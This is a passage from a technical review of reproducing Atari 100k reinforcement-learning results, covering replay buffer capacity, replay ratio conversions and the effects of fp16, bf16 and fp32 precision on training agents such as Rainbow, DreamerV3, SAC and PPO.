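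The last column is an extreme case because a standard Rainbow run lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million steps, and contains 12.5 million updates, so no transition can become 25 million updates old. The agent with 100,000 slots made 250 updates per step and would have reached 12.5 million updates after 50,000 steps, with its buffer half full. Its score was 74.9% below that of an agent with a thousand times as much experience, so the result doesn't show that many updates per step are harmful at a fixed amount of experience. BBF gets its best results on Atari 100k with eight updates per step.

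Newer data generally helped, with one exception. With 10 million slots, reducing the maximum age from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the gain from 28.7% to 18.3%. Fedus and colleagues traced the drop to two games where rewards are rare, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents that trained only on recent data did not seem to find the rewards. Private Eye is also one of the 26 games in Atari 100k.

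### Why Rainbow benefits and DQN does not

By contrast, DQN's score barely changed when Fedus and colleagues raised its replay capacity from 1 million to 10 million. The change was 0.1% with the replay ratio fixed and −0.4% with the age of the oldest data fixed. They tested only a larger buffer, so the result does not show that DQN would do equally well with a smaller one.

The Dopamine version of Rainbow adds four components to DQN. It draws transitions with large errors more often (prioritized replay), uses the Adam optimizer, predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single value, and trains on n-step returns. On 20 games, Fedus and colleagues separately added each component to DQN and removed each one from Rainbow. Of these changes, only adding n-step returns let DQN benefit from the larger buffer, and only removing them stopped Rainbow from benefiting.

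An n-step return includes several real rewards before it relies on the network's own estimate. With n = 3, the target is

target = r(t) + γ · r(t+1) + γ² · r(t+2) + γ³ · max Q(s(t+3), a').

The usual one-step target contains only the first reward, but an n-step target also includes later ones, such as those at t+1 and t+2. These later rewards depend on the actions the agent took when it collected the data. The current policy might act differently, and most agents do not correct for this. The mismatch should be worse for older data, so it is surprising that n-step agents benefit from large buffers.

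Fedus and colleagues tested two explanations for why DQN benefits from a larger buffer when it uses n-step returns. The first is that the factor γ³ reduces the influence of the network's own, possibly wrong, estimates. But one-step DQN with the same smaller factor still didn't benefit from a larger buffer. The second is that n-step returns are noisier, because they include more random events, and a larger, more stable set of data compensates for the noise. If so, the benefit should shrink in a less random environment. When they turned sticky actions off, the gains from a larger buffer did shrink, more so for larger n, but they did not disappear, so noise is only part of the explanation.

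Many Atari 100k agents use long returns. DER uses 20 steps and DrQ uses 10, compared with 3 in Rainbow. The experiments suggest that such agents are more sensitive to replay capacity than a one-step agent, but many Atari 100k runs do not use sticky actions, which should make the effect smaller.

### Evidence that large buffers can hurt

Zhang and Sutton (2017) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about size in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, finding that both very small and very large buffers slowed learning. They trained Q-learning agents with buffers of 100 to 1 million transitions on a simple grid world, Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game) and Pong. In Pong, the agents read the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. The neural networks had one hidden layer of 50 or 100 units.

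On the grid world, a neural network learned nothing with a buffer of 100 transitions, learned quickly with 10,000, and failed to find the best solution with 100,000 or 1 million. On Lunar Lander, a buffer of 1,000 worked best and the two largest failed. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a mathematical analysis of a simplified learner, also concludes that too much or too little memory can slow learning.

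Zhang and Sutton explain the harm as a delay. If the agent draws one transition per step from a full buffer of m transitions, the probability that it draws a particular new one within k steps is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

If one transition is drawn uniformly from a full buffer at each step, the chance that a new transition is replayed within 1,000 steps is 63% for a buffer of 1,000 transitions, 9.5% for 10,000 and 0.1% for 1 million. With a large buffer, an important discovery may therefore take a long time to affect the policy. In "A Deeper Look at Experience Replay", adding the newest transition to every batch made the agents much less sensitive to capacity on a grid world and Lunar Lander, but it helped little on Pong.

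Fedus and colleagues saw no such harm in DQN on Atari. In the lecture slides *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, Machado finds this unsurprising because Zhang and Sutton's networks had only one hidden layer. Zhang and Sutton also made one update per step, so at the same capacity their oldest data were four times as old, measured in updates, as DQN's. For an agent that learns from Atari images, the results of Fedus and colleagues are the better guide because their network and games are much closer to those in the benchmark. The delay still exists, though, and depends on batch size and replay ratio as well as capacity.

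In the earlier study, when Zhang and Sutton stored the Q-values of the grid world in a table, learning slowed as the buffer grew from 100 to 100,000 transitions and then partly recovered at 1 million. Training lasted fewer than 1 million steps, so the largest buffer never filled and never discarded a transition. They call this a special case, but on Atari 100k it is normal for the buffer never to discard data.

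### Smaller buffers and newer data

Two 2026 papers examine whether agents need such large buffers. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) tried to get the benefit of 1 million transitions from far fewer. They compared buffers of 20,000, 100,000 and 1 million transitions on 12 Atari games, with ten seeds per game and 50 million frames per run. The baseline was Double DQN (a version of DQN that reduces overestimation of Q-values) with a replay ratio of 0.25.

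Shrinking a buffer by keeping only every tenth transition can fail, and Panahi and colleagues show why. The target for a transition contains the network's estimate of Q in the next state. In a normal buffer, the next state is usually the start of another stored transition, so training also corrects that estimate. Without the following transition, nothing corrects the estimate directly, and it can drift. In a test in Pinball, a simulated ball game, the estimates of a network trained on such isolated transitions diverged.

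Their method keeps the newest transitions in a small ordinary buffer. As old transitions leave it, the method merges each group of ten into one, which stores the first state and action, the discounted sum of the ten rewards, and the state and action after the tenth step. Each merged transition ends where the next one starts, so training corrects all the estimates that appear in targets. Since older policies tended to collect lower rewards, the method also gives more weight to targets above the current estimate than to those below it.

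With 10,000 recent and 90,000 merged transitions, the buffer covers about 910,000 steps of play. It did slightly better overall than an ordinary buffer of 1 million, with better results on six games, worse on five and a tie on one. It also beat an ordinary buffer of 100,000 in 82 of 120 paired runs. With 20,000 transitions in total, it covers only about 110,000 steps. It still beat an ordinary buffer of that size in 80 of 120 pairs, but did not quite match the buffer of 1 million. For a re-run, an ordinary buffer of 20,000 is a clear handicap over a long training run, but it could help or hurt on a single game, since a small buffer did better than a large one on some games.

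Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* that the benefit of sampling non-uniformly from the buffer depends mainly on replay volume, the number of transitions replayed per environment step (replay ratio times batch size). They trained an agent on 13 simulated humanoid robot tasks with replay ratios from 1/16 to 2 and batch sizes from 16 to 256. Sampling newer transitions more often helped a lot when replay volume was low, but made little difference when it was high, because uniform sampling then already included many recent transitions.

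In another experiment, on 20 humanoid tasks, Korniak and colleagues compared ways of favouring recent data. One is to use a smaller buffer, so that old transitions are never sampled. Sampling uniformly from the last 300,000 transitions gave a 4.6% larger area under the learning curve than sampling uniformly from a buffer of 1 million. A sampler that kept all the data but smoothly raised the probability of newer transitions increased the area by 12.9%. A third, which concentrated more sharply on recent data, reduced it by 41.4%. All three had the same average recency, so the variety of the sampled data mattered as well.

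Sampling also mattered on Atari. Korniak and colleagues trained DQN on 56 games for 10 million steps with a buffer of 1 million, and changing only the sampling rule, from uniform to their smooth one, raised the area under the IQM curve by 18.9%. DQN has a low replay volume of 8, which fits their explanation. Because the improvement was this large, a re-run should use the same sampling rule as the original, even if the buffer has the right size.

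### Memory and how to save it

Researchers shrink buffers mainly because images take up a lot of space. With the usual Atari preprocessing, one greyscale image has 84 × 84 pixels at one byte each, or 7,056 bytes. The agent sees a stack of the four latest images, which takes 28,224 bytes. A transition contains one stack for the state and another for the next state, so a simple implementation stores 56,448 bytes for each. A buffer of 1 million transitions then takes about 56 GB, more memory than many graphics cards and desktop computers have.

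Most of this is duplication. Consecutive stacks share three of their four images, and each image appears in up to eight stored positions. If the buffer stores each image once and assembles the stacks when the agent draws a batch, it needs only one new image per step:

1,000,000 × 7,056 bytes ≈ 7.1 GB.

The agent's training data stay the same, provided the code never stacks images from two episodes or from both sides of the point where new data overwrite old. Storing the pixels as 16-bit numbers instead of single bytes would double the memory they take up.

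Compression can save more. *Differentially Encoded Observation Spaces for Perceptive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that stores mainly the pixels that change between images. Across ten Atari games, it made the buffer of QR-DQN, a variant of DQN, 9.9 times smaller on average. Final rewards stayed within one standard deviation of those without compression, but training was 29% slower. The default buffer of 1 million images in *Dopamine* takes up to 1.2 GB on disk when compressed.

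Both approaches save memory without discarding experience, which makes them safer in a re-run than a smaller capacity. Removing duplicate images also reduces the relative saving from Endpoint Replay. That method stores a tenth as many transitions, so in the simple layout it needs about 5.6 GB instead of 56 GB. But its merged transitions start ten steps apart, so their stacks share no images and each transition adds four new ones. With duplicates removed, its 90,000 merged and 10,000 ordinary transitions need about 370,000 images, or 2.6 GB, compared with 7.1 GB for an ordinary buffer of 1 million transitions. The saving therefore falls from a factor of 10 to a factor of 2.7.

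Reducing capacity can also change what a comparison measures. *Reverse Experience Replay* (2019) compares a new replay order with ordinary replay on Breakout, giving both agents 100,000 transitions instead of Rainbow's 1 million. According to the paper, 40 million frames are not enough to train the network well with ordinary replay at this capacity. The new method gave more stable results, but the experiment does not show whether it would still have an advantage over a baseline with the usual buffer.

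### Capacity in a run of 100,000 steps

An agent that takes 100,000 steps collects 100,000 transitions, so a buffer with at least that many slots never overwrites anything. With uniform sampling, a buffer of 100,000 therefore gives exactly the same training data as one of 1 million. Storing all the data takes 5.6 GB in the simple layout and 0.7 GB without duplicates, so there is little reason to reduce the capacity.

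*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), which introduced DrQ, lists the agent's Atari 100k memory size as "Unbounded". DrQ starts learning after 1,600 steps and then makes one update per step on 32 transitions. By the end of a run it has made about 98,400 updates, so its oldest data is that many updates old. Panahi and colleagues mention that widely used implementations of DreamerV3 have a buffer of 1 million, which also never fills in 100,000 steps.

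The table below compares the data in such a run with that in DQN's standard run, where the buffer does fill, assuming 32 transitions per update. BBF appears at its usual eight updates per step and at the two that Feigenbaum and colleagues used to save compute.

| Run | Replay ratio | Oldest data at the end (updates) | Transitions replayed per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 200 million frames, 1 million slots | 0.25 | 250,000 | 8 |
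| DrQ, 100,000 steps | 1 | about 98,400 | 32 |
| BBF, 100,000 steps | 2 | about 200,000 | 64 |
| BBF, 100,000 steps | 8 | about 800,000 | 256 |

Changing the replay ratio changes the age of the data, measured in updates, even when the buffer keeps everything. This measure describes BBF less well than DQN because BBF partially resets its network.

A buffer with fewer than 100,000 slots changes the training data. With DrQ's settings, the agent draws 32 transitions uniformly from the buffer at each step after step 1,600. If the buffer keeps everything, the agent draws each transition less often as the buffer grows, and it draws a transition from step i about 32 × ln(100,000 / i) times by the end of training. If the buffer keeps only the last 10,000 transitions, the agent draws most transitions about 32 times before they are discarded.

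| Step at which the agent collected the transition | Expected draws, buffer keeps everything | Expected draws, buffer keeps 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 132 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 74 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 22 | 32 |
| 90,000 | 3.4 | 32 |

The total number of draws is the same in both cases, but the smaller buffer shifts many of them from early to late data. The agent trains about nine times as often on a transition from step 90,000, and it can no longer train on a rare reward it found at step 5,000. This could make runs fail in a game such as Freeway, where success can depend on a few early rewards.

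The experiments above don't settle whether a smaller buffer would raise or lower scores at this budget. Rainbow lost 31.9% with 100,000 slots, but over 50 million steps, so the buffer held only 0.2% of the experience. The 4.6% gain with 300,000 slots came from a setup that is closer in one respect: by the settings that Korniak and colleagues list, training lasted 1 million steps, so their larger buffer never overwrote anything either. But their tasks were robot control without images, and their agent used one-step returns. For agents with long returns, such as DER and DrQ, a loss seems more likely than a gain. BBF's replay volume of 256 should make it less sensitive to buffer size than DrQ, if the pattern from the robot tasks carries over to Atari. Keeping all the data in a re-run avoids this uncertainty.

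Extra capacity is harmless only if the code uses the capacity setting for nothing besides limiting storage. The smooth sampler of Korniak and colleagues also uses it to set sampling probabilities, giving the transition at position i, counted from the oldest, a probability proportional to 2^(10 · i / (capacity − 1)). With a capacity of 100,000, the newest transition at the end of an Atari 100k run is 1,024 times as likely to be sampled as the oldest. With a capacity of 1 million, it is only about twice as likely, because the data fill only a tenth of the buffer. The two runs would therefore train on very different batches despite storing the same data.

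Confusing units can cause a similar error. Someone who takes "100k" to mean emulator frames might set the capacity to 25,000 steps, a quarter of the run, and the program would give no warning. Logging the number of transitions in the buffer and the number of optimizer updates at the end of training makes these mistakes easy to detect. For DrQ, there should be 100,000 transitions and about 98,400 updates.

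### Converting DreamerV3's train ratio

DreamerV3 measures replay in different units, which makes its settings easy to misread. Each of its updates uses a batch of sequences, each several time steps long, instead of a batch of single transitions. Its train ratio is the number of replayed time steps per environment step. To get the replay ratio, divide it by the number of time steps in one batch:

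replay ratio = train ratio / (sequences per batch × time steps per sequence).

Each update on a batch of 16 sequences of 64 time steps covers 1,024 time steps. The table converts several train ratios for this batch shape.

| Train ratio | Updates per step | Updates in 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.031 | 3,125 |
| 128 | 0.125 | 12,500 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 25,000 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 100,000 |

A train ratio of 128 therefore means one update every eight steps, not 128 updates per step. The conversion needs the batch shape from the configuration used in the run, because halving the sequence length at the same train ratio doubles the number of updates. It must also count agent steps, because dividing the replayed time steps by the 400,000 emulator frames of an Atari 100k run gives a train ratio four times too small.

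The train ratio is what Korniak and colleagues call replay volume. DrQ makes one update on 32 transitions per step, so its train ratio is 32. DreamerV3, with a train ratio of 1,024 and the batch shape above, also makes one update per step but replays 32 times as much data. Two agents with the same replay ratio therefore have the same replay volume only if their batches are the same size.

*Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) compares its agent with DreamerV3 on 47 Atari games over 20 million frames. The agent makes 0.0625 updates per step, and each update uses 16 sequences of 32 time steps, half of which only prepare the network's memory. At 512 time steps per update, this is a train ratio of 32. DreamerV3 makes fewer updates by default. Pan and Schölkopf raised its number of updates to match their agent's and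 adjusted its batch size to keep the total number of real frames in its training the same.

The match is still incomplete because DreamerV3's policy learns from generated trajectories, so it sees many more time steps than the train ratio indicates. Pan and Schölkopf mention that this makes a direct comparison difficult. They also lowered DreamerV3's image resolution, reduced its action set and changed its discount factor to match their own settings. Their agent was competitive with this modified DreamerV3 at a medium network size and more sample-efficient at the largest. The default DreamerV3 might have scored higher or lower.

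## Choosing full or half precision

A re-run can use the right replay buffer and replay ratio and still round numbers differently from the original. Neural networks have traditionally used fp32. Many agents now do some of their computation in fp16 or bf16, because 16-bit numbers take half the memory and GPUs process them faster. An agent that stores everything in a 16-bit format tends to crash or learn badly unless its code has special corrections. Mixed precision, which keeps the weights in fp32, is safer, though it has not worked equally well for every algorithm. No one has yet measured how either choice affects Atari 100k scores.

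### Range and spacing

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits give a power of two, and the fraction bits give the digits. A format with p fraction bits has 2^p evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits bring neighbouring values closer together.

| Format | Sign, exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Gap between 1 and the next larger value |
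|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^−45 | 0.00000012 |
| fp16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10^−8 | 0.00098 |
| bf16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 9.2 × 10^−41 | 0.0078 |

The gap doubles at every power of two. Between 8 and 16, fp16 values are 0.0078 apart and bf16 values 0.0625 apart.

### How 16-bit training goes wrong

Most of the trouble starts in the optimizer. Adam, which Rainbow and many later agents use, keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. At each update it moves the weight by

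learning rate × m / (√v + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose the gradient of one weight stays at 0.0001. Its square, 10^−8, is less than half of fp16's smallest positive value, so it rounds to zero, and v, Adam's running average of squared gradients, stays at zero. With ε = 0.00001, the gradient divided by √v + ε should be 0.0001 / 0.00011 = 0.91. In fp16 it is 0.0001 / 0.00001 = 10, so the weight moves 11 times too far. With Adam's usual ε of 10^−8, ε also rounds to zero, and the program divides by zero. Larger gradients can also fail to change v, because Adam usually multiplies the squared gradient by 0.001 before adding it. A gradient of 0.005 then adds only 2.5 × 10^−8, which also rounds to zero.

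An update can also vanish when the program adds it to a weight. Adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1.0 should give 1.0003, but the nearest fp16 values are 1.0 and 1.00098, so the weight stays at 1.0. A thousand such updates would raise the weight to 1.3 in fp32 but leave it unchanged in fp16. The gap between fp16 values is half as wide just below 1, so subtracting 0.0003 does change the weight, but to 0.99951 instead of 0.9997, a step about 60% too large.

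Adam's steps are usually no larger than about the learning rate, so we can work out which weights are at risk of losing updates to rounding. The table gives the size at which adding the learning rate to a weight stops changing it. The higher learning rate is a common choice for Adam, and the lower one is DreamerV3's.

| Learning rate | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 1.0 | 0.125 |
| 0.00004 | 0.125 | 0.016 |

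Few weights in a typical network are as large as 1, but many are larger than 0.016. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) is about this failure in vision-language-action models, which control robots.

Large numbers cause the opposite problem. fp16 can store a gradient of 300, but its square is 90,000, which overflows to infinity. Adam then divides by an infinite √v, so the weight stops moving. Since v is a running average, it stays infinite for the rest of training. Gradient clipping can fail in a similar way. It computes the gradient norm from the sum of all squared gradients and shrinks the gradients if the norm exceeds a limit. If the norm is infinite, the shrinking factor is zero, and the whole network misses the update.

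bf16 avoids the vanishing square and the overflow because its range is about as wide as fp32's, but it loses more small updates than fp16. Most of these errors produce no warning. Training stops visibly only when an invalid operation, such as zero divided by zero, produces a NaN ("not a number"), which then spreads through the network.

### Mixed precision and loss scaling

Mixed precision addresses the lost updates by keeping a master copy of the weights in fp32. The program converts the weights to 16 bits for the large matrix multiplications, then applies the update to the fp32 copy. Adam's averages also stay in fp32, so the square of the 0.0001 gradient from the example above doesn't round to zero. However, the optimizer's memory doesn't shrink.

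With fp16, gradients can still round to zero before they reach the optimizer. Loss scaling reduces this risk by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a large factor. A gradient of 10^−8 rounds to zero in fp16, but with a factor of 1,024 it becomes about 0.00001, which fp16 can store. The program then divides it by 1,024 in fp32. In PyTorch, autocast picks a format for each operation and GradScaler scales the loss. If a scaled gradient overflows, GradScaler skips the update and lowers the factor.

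Loss scaling does not prevent underflow in an optimizer that also runs in fp16. After the program divides by the scaling factor, a gradient of 0.0001 is back at its original size, and its square still rounds to zero.

bf16 usually needs no loss scaling. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) found that it matched the best fp32 results in image classification, speech recognition, language modelling, generative networks and recommendation systems. Training took the same number of iterations and needed no new hyperparameters. All of these tasks learn from data that the network does not collect itself, so the study leaves reinforcement learning open.

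### Why errors feed back in reinforcement learning

An agent collects its own training data, so a rounding error that changes one action also changes the data for later updates. Even a small rounding error can change the action. Suppose a Q-learning agent estimates the values of two actions as 10.01 and 10.03. In bf16, both round to 10.0, and the program typically breaks the tie by taking whichever action comes first in its list, which may be the worse one. In fp16, the two values remain distinct. Q-learning also uses the network's own estimates in its targets, so rounding errors can enter the training targets even when the actions stay the same. DreamerV3 stores the network's internal states in the replay buffer alongside the images, so the buffer's contents also depend on the number format.

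An fp16 run and an fp32 run with the same seed will soon follow different trajectories, much as two runs with different seeds do, but neither trajectory is necessarily worse. One pair of diverging learning curves is therefore weak evidence about whether fp16 harms the agent.

When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another trains the model on them, and both compute the probability of each answer. If they round differently, the probability computed in training differs from the one used to generate the answer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from bf16 to fp16 substantially reduced this mismatch and improved performance with several algorithms.

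In *Relax* (2026), a similar switch on a model with 4 billion parameters cut the average gap between the two log-probabilities from 0.0122 to 0.0016. The fp16 model reached positive rewards after about 15 training steps, compared with 30 for bf16, but the final rewards differed by less than 0.03. An Atari re-run could have a similar mismatch if the agent plays in one format and trains in another, which is easy to check in the code.

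### Soft actor-critic in half precision

The most careful test of half precision in standard reinforcement learning is *Low-Precision Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Björck, Chen and colleagues. They tested soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm for robot control that rewards the agent for high returns and varied actions, on six simulated control tasks, with 15 seeds in the main runs. Plain fp16 crashed, and both loss scaling and mixed precision performed poorly. After six changes to the numerical calculations, which left the algorithm and its hyperparameters the same, SAC in fp16 matched fp32 while cutting memory use by a factor of about 1.9 and running up to 2.2 times as fast.

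hAdam, a modified version of Adam, stores w = √v instead of v. It updates w with the function hypot(a, b) = √(a² + b²), which computers can evaluate without squaring a or b. For a gradient of 0.0001, the new term in w is √0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0000032, which fp16 can store.

Ordinary loss scaling removes the scaling factor from the gradient before passing it to Adam, while compound loss scaling leaves it in. If every gradient is 1,000 times too large, both m and √v are too, and the factor cancels when Adam divides m by √v. When the scaling factor changes, the stored averages must be rescaled to match.

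SAC draws actions from a normal distribution and needs the probability of each action. The formula contains (x − μ)² / σ², where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. In half precision, σ² rounds to zero when σ is 0.0001. Computing (x − μ) / σ first and then squaring it gives the same answer without computing σ².

SAC keeps each action between −1 and 1 by passing a number u through tanh, so its formula for the action's probability includes log(1 − tanh²(u)). At u = 5, tanh(u) is 0.99991, which fp16 rounds to 1, so the program takes the logarithm of zero. An equivalent formula avoids this by using softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), but e^x overflows in fp16 when x is above about 11. The modified code returns x directly for such values, because softplus(x) is then almost exactly x.

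Kahan summation, a standard technique in numerical computing, stores the part of each addition that rounding removed and includes it in the next one. In the example with the weight of 1.0, the first update of 0.0003 still leaves the weight unchanged, but the program stores the 0.0003. The second update brings the total to 0.0006, and the weight rounds up to 1.00098. The program then stores the excess of 0.00038 and subtracts it from the next update.

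SAC calculates its targets with a second copy of the Q-network, which moves a small fraction of the way towards the current network at each step, often 0.5%. If a weight is 1.0 in the copy and 1.05 in the current network, the step is 0.00025, which is too small to change the copy's weight in fp16. Björck and colleagues also applied Kahan summation to this copy, so that changes lost to rounding are carried over to later steps.

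Several of these changes also apply to Q-learning agents on Atari, because those agents use Adam and often a target network. The changes to the normal distribution and tanh do not apply, since Atari agents choose from a small set of discrete actions.

### PPO in half precision

Wu and Chen (2026), in *Structure-Aware Numerical Stabilization for Half-Precision Proximal Policy Optimization*, found that applying the SAC corrections to PPO gave only limited gains that varied between tasks. PPO has no target network or replay buffer, but it repeatedly compares the current policy with the one that collected the data. They therefore designed PPO-FP16, which stores more than 99.9% of its persistent training state in fp16 and protects three kinds of quantities.

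Some statistics affect a whole batch or the whole network. PPO normalizes each batch by a mean and standard deviation, so an error in either changes the learning signal for every sample. PPO-FP16 calculates these two in fp32. To compute the gradient norm for clipping, it divides all gradients by the largest one before squaring them. With gradients of 300 and 400, the direct fp16 calculation overflows, while the rescaled one gives 400 × √(0.75² + 1²) = 500. In a stress test on 24 sets of large gradients, the direct fp16 calculation failed on all 24 and the rescaled one on none.

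PPO-FP16 also preserves small changes in the policy. PPO uses the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities to limit how far the policy can move, and usually calculates it from the difference of their logarithms. If the logarithms are −5.0003 and −5.0010, the difference is 0.0007, but fp16 rounds both to −5.0 and the difference is lost. PPO-FP16 instead calculates the difference from the changes in the policy's mean and standard deviation. On data from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this reduced the average error from 0.00107 to 0.000047.

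The remaining protection covers the optimizer and the weights. In fp16, standard Adam rounded 64.55% of its v values to zero, and its updates were up to 124 times as large as in fp32. Storing √v instead, as in hAdam, lowered these figures to 0.58% and 1.07. PPO-FP16 also saves memory by sharing one √v among all the weights in a row of a matrix. It accumulates lost updates only for the parameter that controls how random the agent's actions are.

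Plain fp16 did not immediately produce NaNs or infinities. When Wu and Chen gave it the same training data as fp32, its measures of policy change soon diverged from fp32's, and so did its learning curves in full training runs. In a separate experiment with three seeds on HalfCheetah, a running task, plain fp16 failed a 20,480-step stability test. With only the optimizer protection, the agent trained and averaged a return of 293 over the run. Protecting the shared statistics raised this to 466, and protecting the policy changes raised it to 618. Without the optimizer protection, the agent crashed even with the other two protections.

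The main comparison covered six control tasks, with five seeds per task and 512,000 steps per run. It did not include plain fp16. The table gives the average return over all of training, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | fp32 | Mixed precision, fp16 | Mixed precision, bf16 | PPO-FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 832 ± 754 | 847 ± 672 | 1,131 ± 595 | 1,085 ± 259 |
| Hopper | 1,684 ± 364 | 1,608 ± 624 | 1,609 ± 440 | 1,667 ± 446 |
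| Walker2d | 1,321 ± 616 | 945 ± 183 | 1,012 ± 331 | 1,388 ± 444 |
| Humanoid | 367 ± 22 | 381 ± 13 | 397 ± 23 | 448 ± 33 |
| Swimmer | 54.4 ± 20.2 | 54.0 ± 18.7 | 52.9 ± 11.3 | 54.0 ± 15.3 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 7,506 ± 242 | 7,533 ± 139 | 7,519 ± 270 | 7,929 ± 125 |

Each mixed-precision version had a higher average than fp32 on three tasks and a lower one on the other three. The largest gap, on Walker2d, is indistinguishable from chance with five seeds, because the fp32 average there has a standard error of about 275. These results suggest that mixed precision does not consistently cause PPO large losses, though a loss of 10% or more on a given task remains possible.

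PPO-FP16 had the best average rank, 1.90 out of four, compared with 2.83 for fp32. This does not show that rounding helps learning, because the confidence interval for the difference from fp32 included zero and PPO-FP16 also changes the optimizer by sharing √v across a row. The comparison did not include an fp32 agent with the same shared values, which would have separated the effect of the number format from that of the optimizer change.

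Wu and Chen also stored the weights, gradients and optimizer averages in bf16, with the same three protections. This agent achieved only 10.7% to 79.6% of PPO-FP16's average return, depending on the task. Mixed precision with bf16 had no such problem, even though both agents did their main calculations in bf16. The obvious difference is that mixed precision keeps a master copy of the weights in fp32. This fits the explanation that small updates are lost to rounding when the weights are in bf16, but Wu and Chen did not measure individual updates to confirm it. For a re-run, keeping the weights in fp32 matters more than which 16-bit format the network computes in.

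Mixed precision did poorly with SAC but about as well as fp32 with PPO. This could be because SAC's probability formula is more numerically delicate, or because the PPO experiments used newer software. Nobody has run both algorithms with the same mixed-precision code, so one cannot assume that a third algorithm will behave like PPO.

On small networks, the speedup from half precision is also smaller than the headline figures. On a laptop GPU with 64 units per layer, a PPO update took 0.363 milliseconds in fp32 and 0.395 with fp16 mixed precision. With 2,048 units, the times were 16.8 and 8.2 milliseconds. Mixed precision left peak memory unchanged at both sizes, while PPO-FP16 cut it by 44.5% at 2,048 units. A small Atari agent may therefore gain little from 16-bit numbers, while a larger one such as BBF has more to gain.

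### What released Atari agents use

It can be hard to tell which format an Atari 100k agent used. The *EfficientZero* GitHub page recommends PyTorch's mixed precision for speed, and its example commands turn it on for both training and testing. Anyone who copies those commands will therefore train in mixed precision, which on a GPU means fp16 unless the code specifies otherwise. A re-run with the option set to "none" would be slower and would also change the arithmetic.

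The DreamerV3 paper lists many hyperparameters, including batch size, learning rate and optimizer settings, but not the number format. Some of these settings would not work in plain fp16. The optimizer's ε is 10^−20, which fp16 rounds to zero. DreamerV3 also predicts rewards and returns as a weighted average of fixed values, or bins, that run from about −485 million to 485 million. The bins are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and about 45% of them would be infinite in fp16.

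These bins need care even in fp32, which can only store multiples of 32 near 485 million. At the start of training, all bins have equal weight, so the positive and negative ones should cancel and the prediction should be zero. If the program adds them in an arbitrary order, rounding errors can leave a nonzero result. Hafner and colleagues therefore recommend adding the positive and negative bins separately, from small to large, and then combining the two sums. A re-implementation that skips this step could start with wrong reward predictions in any format.

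In a GitHub issue opened on September 21, 2023, a DreamerV3 user reported occasional NaNs when training from images in fp16. After the user switched to fp32, the gradient norm was always about 600 million and the model's predicted images turned completely white. Changing the learning rate, the clipping and the weight of the image loss did not help. DreamerV3's author replied that the user's walking task had always worked for him from images, "regardless of precision", and that he had just updated the code with a better optimizer. He asked whether the problem remained, but the discussion contains no answer.

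This is a single report about robot-control tasks, so it cannot show how often the problem occurs or which format is better. A gradient norm of 600 million is far beyond what fp16 can store, so the two symptoms may have had a common cause that fp32 exposed but did not create. The reply also shows that the code version matters, because code from before the update uses a different optimizer. The result of a re-run with that code could reflect the optimizer as well as the number format.

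Re-implementations can also differ from the original code in number format. PyTorch's documentation describes a fast GPU routine for DreamerV3's type of recurrent network that accepts only fp32 or bf16 and keeps the parameters and running sums in fp32. Anyone moving an fp16 agent to this routine has to change the agent's format. The number format of the DreamerV3 re-implementation that Peng and colleagues used therefore needs checking separately from that of the original code.

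A run labelled fp32 may not use full precision throughout. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default allows convolutions, the main operation in image networks, to use a format called TF32, which has the range of fp32 but only 10 fraction bits, as many as fp16. The weights stay in fp32, so lost updates are not a concern, but the run isn't a true full-precision reference unless this option is off.

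### Measuring the effect on Atari 100k

*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (Schmidt and Schmied, 2021) reports the closest Atari experiment. It combined mixed precision with a larger network, larger batches, a higher learning rate and a technique that stabilizes the network's weights. The agent came close to Rainbow's median score with a twentieth of the data and trained in 7.5 hours on one GPU. This shows that a strong Q-learning agent can train in mixed precision.

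The study provides much less evidence about Atari 100k. Its agent trained for 10 million frames, 25 times the Atari 100k budget, and had more time to recover from early errors. The study used three seeds and tested individual changes on five games, only three of which are in Atari 100k. It also reported the score of the best saved version of the agent for each game. Doubling the number of saved versions raised the apparent score by about 10%, so the scoring rule alone could hide a modest effect of precision.

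A proper test would run one agent's code with only the number format changed, comparing true fp32 with fp16 and bf16 mixed precision on the same type of GPU with the same software. Each version would play all 26 games, with an end-of-training score from the same number of evaluation episodes. Evaluation should use the same format as training, since changing it could alter the agent's actions.

The comparison should be paired by game, taking the difference between formats on each game and averaging it over the 26 games, because results vary far more between games than they are likely to between formats. Pairing runs by seed adds little, because the trajectories soon diverge, and even two runs with the same seed and format can differ on a GPU. The experiment also needs enough runs per game to detect the smallest drop in performance that would matter for the comparison at hand. Otherwise, "no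 significant difference" might only mean that there were too few runs.

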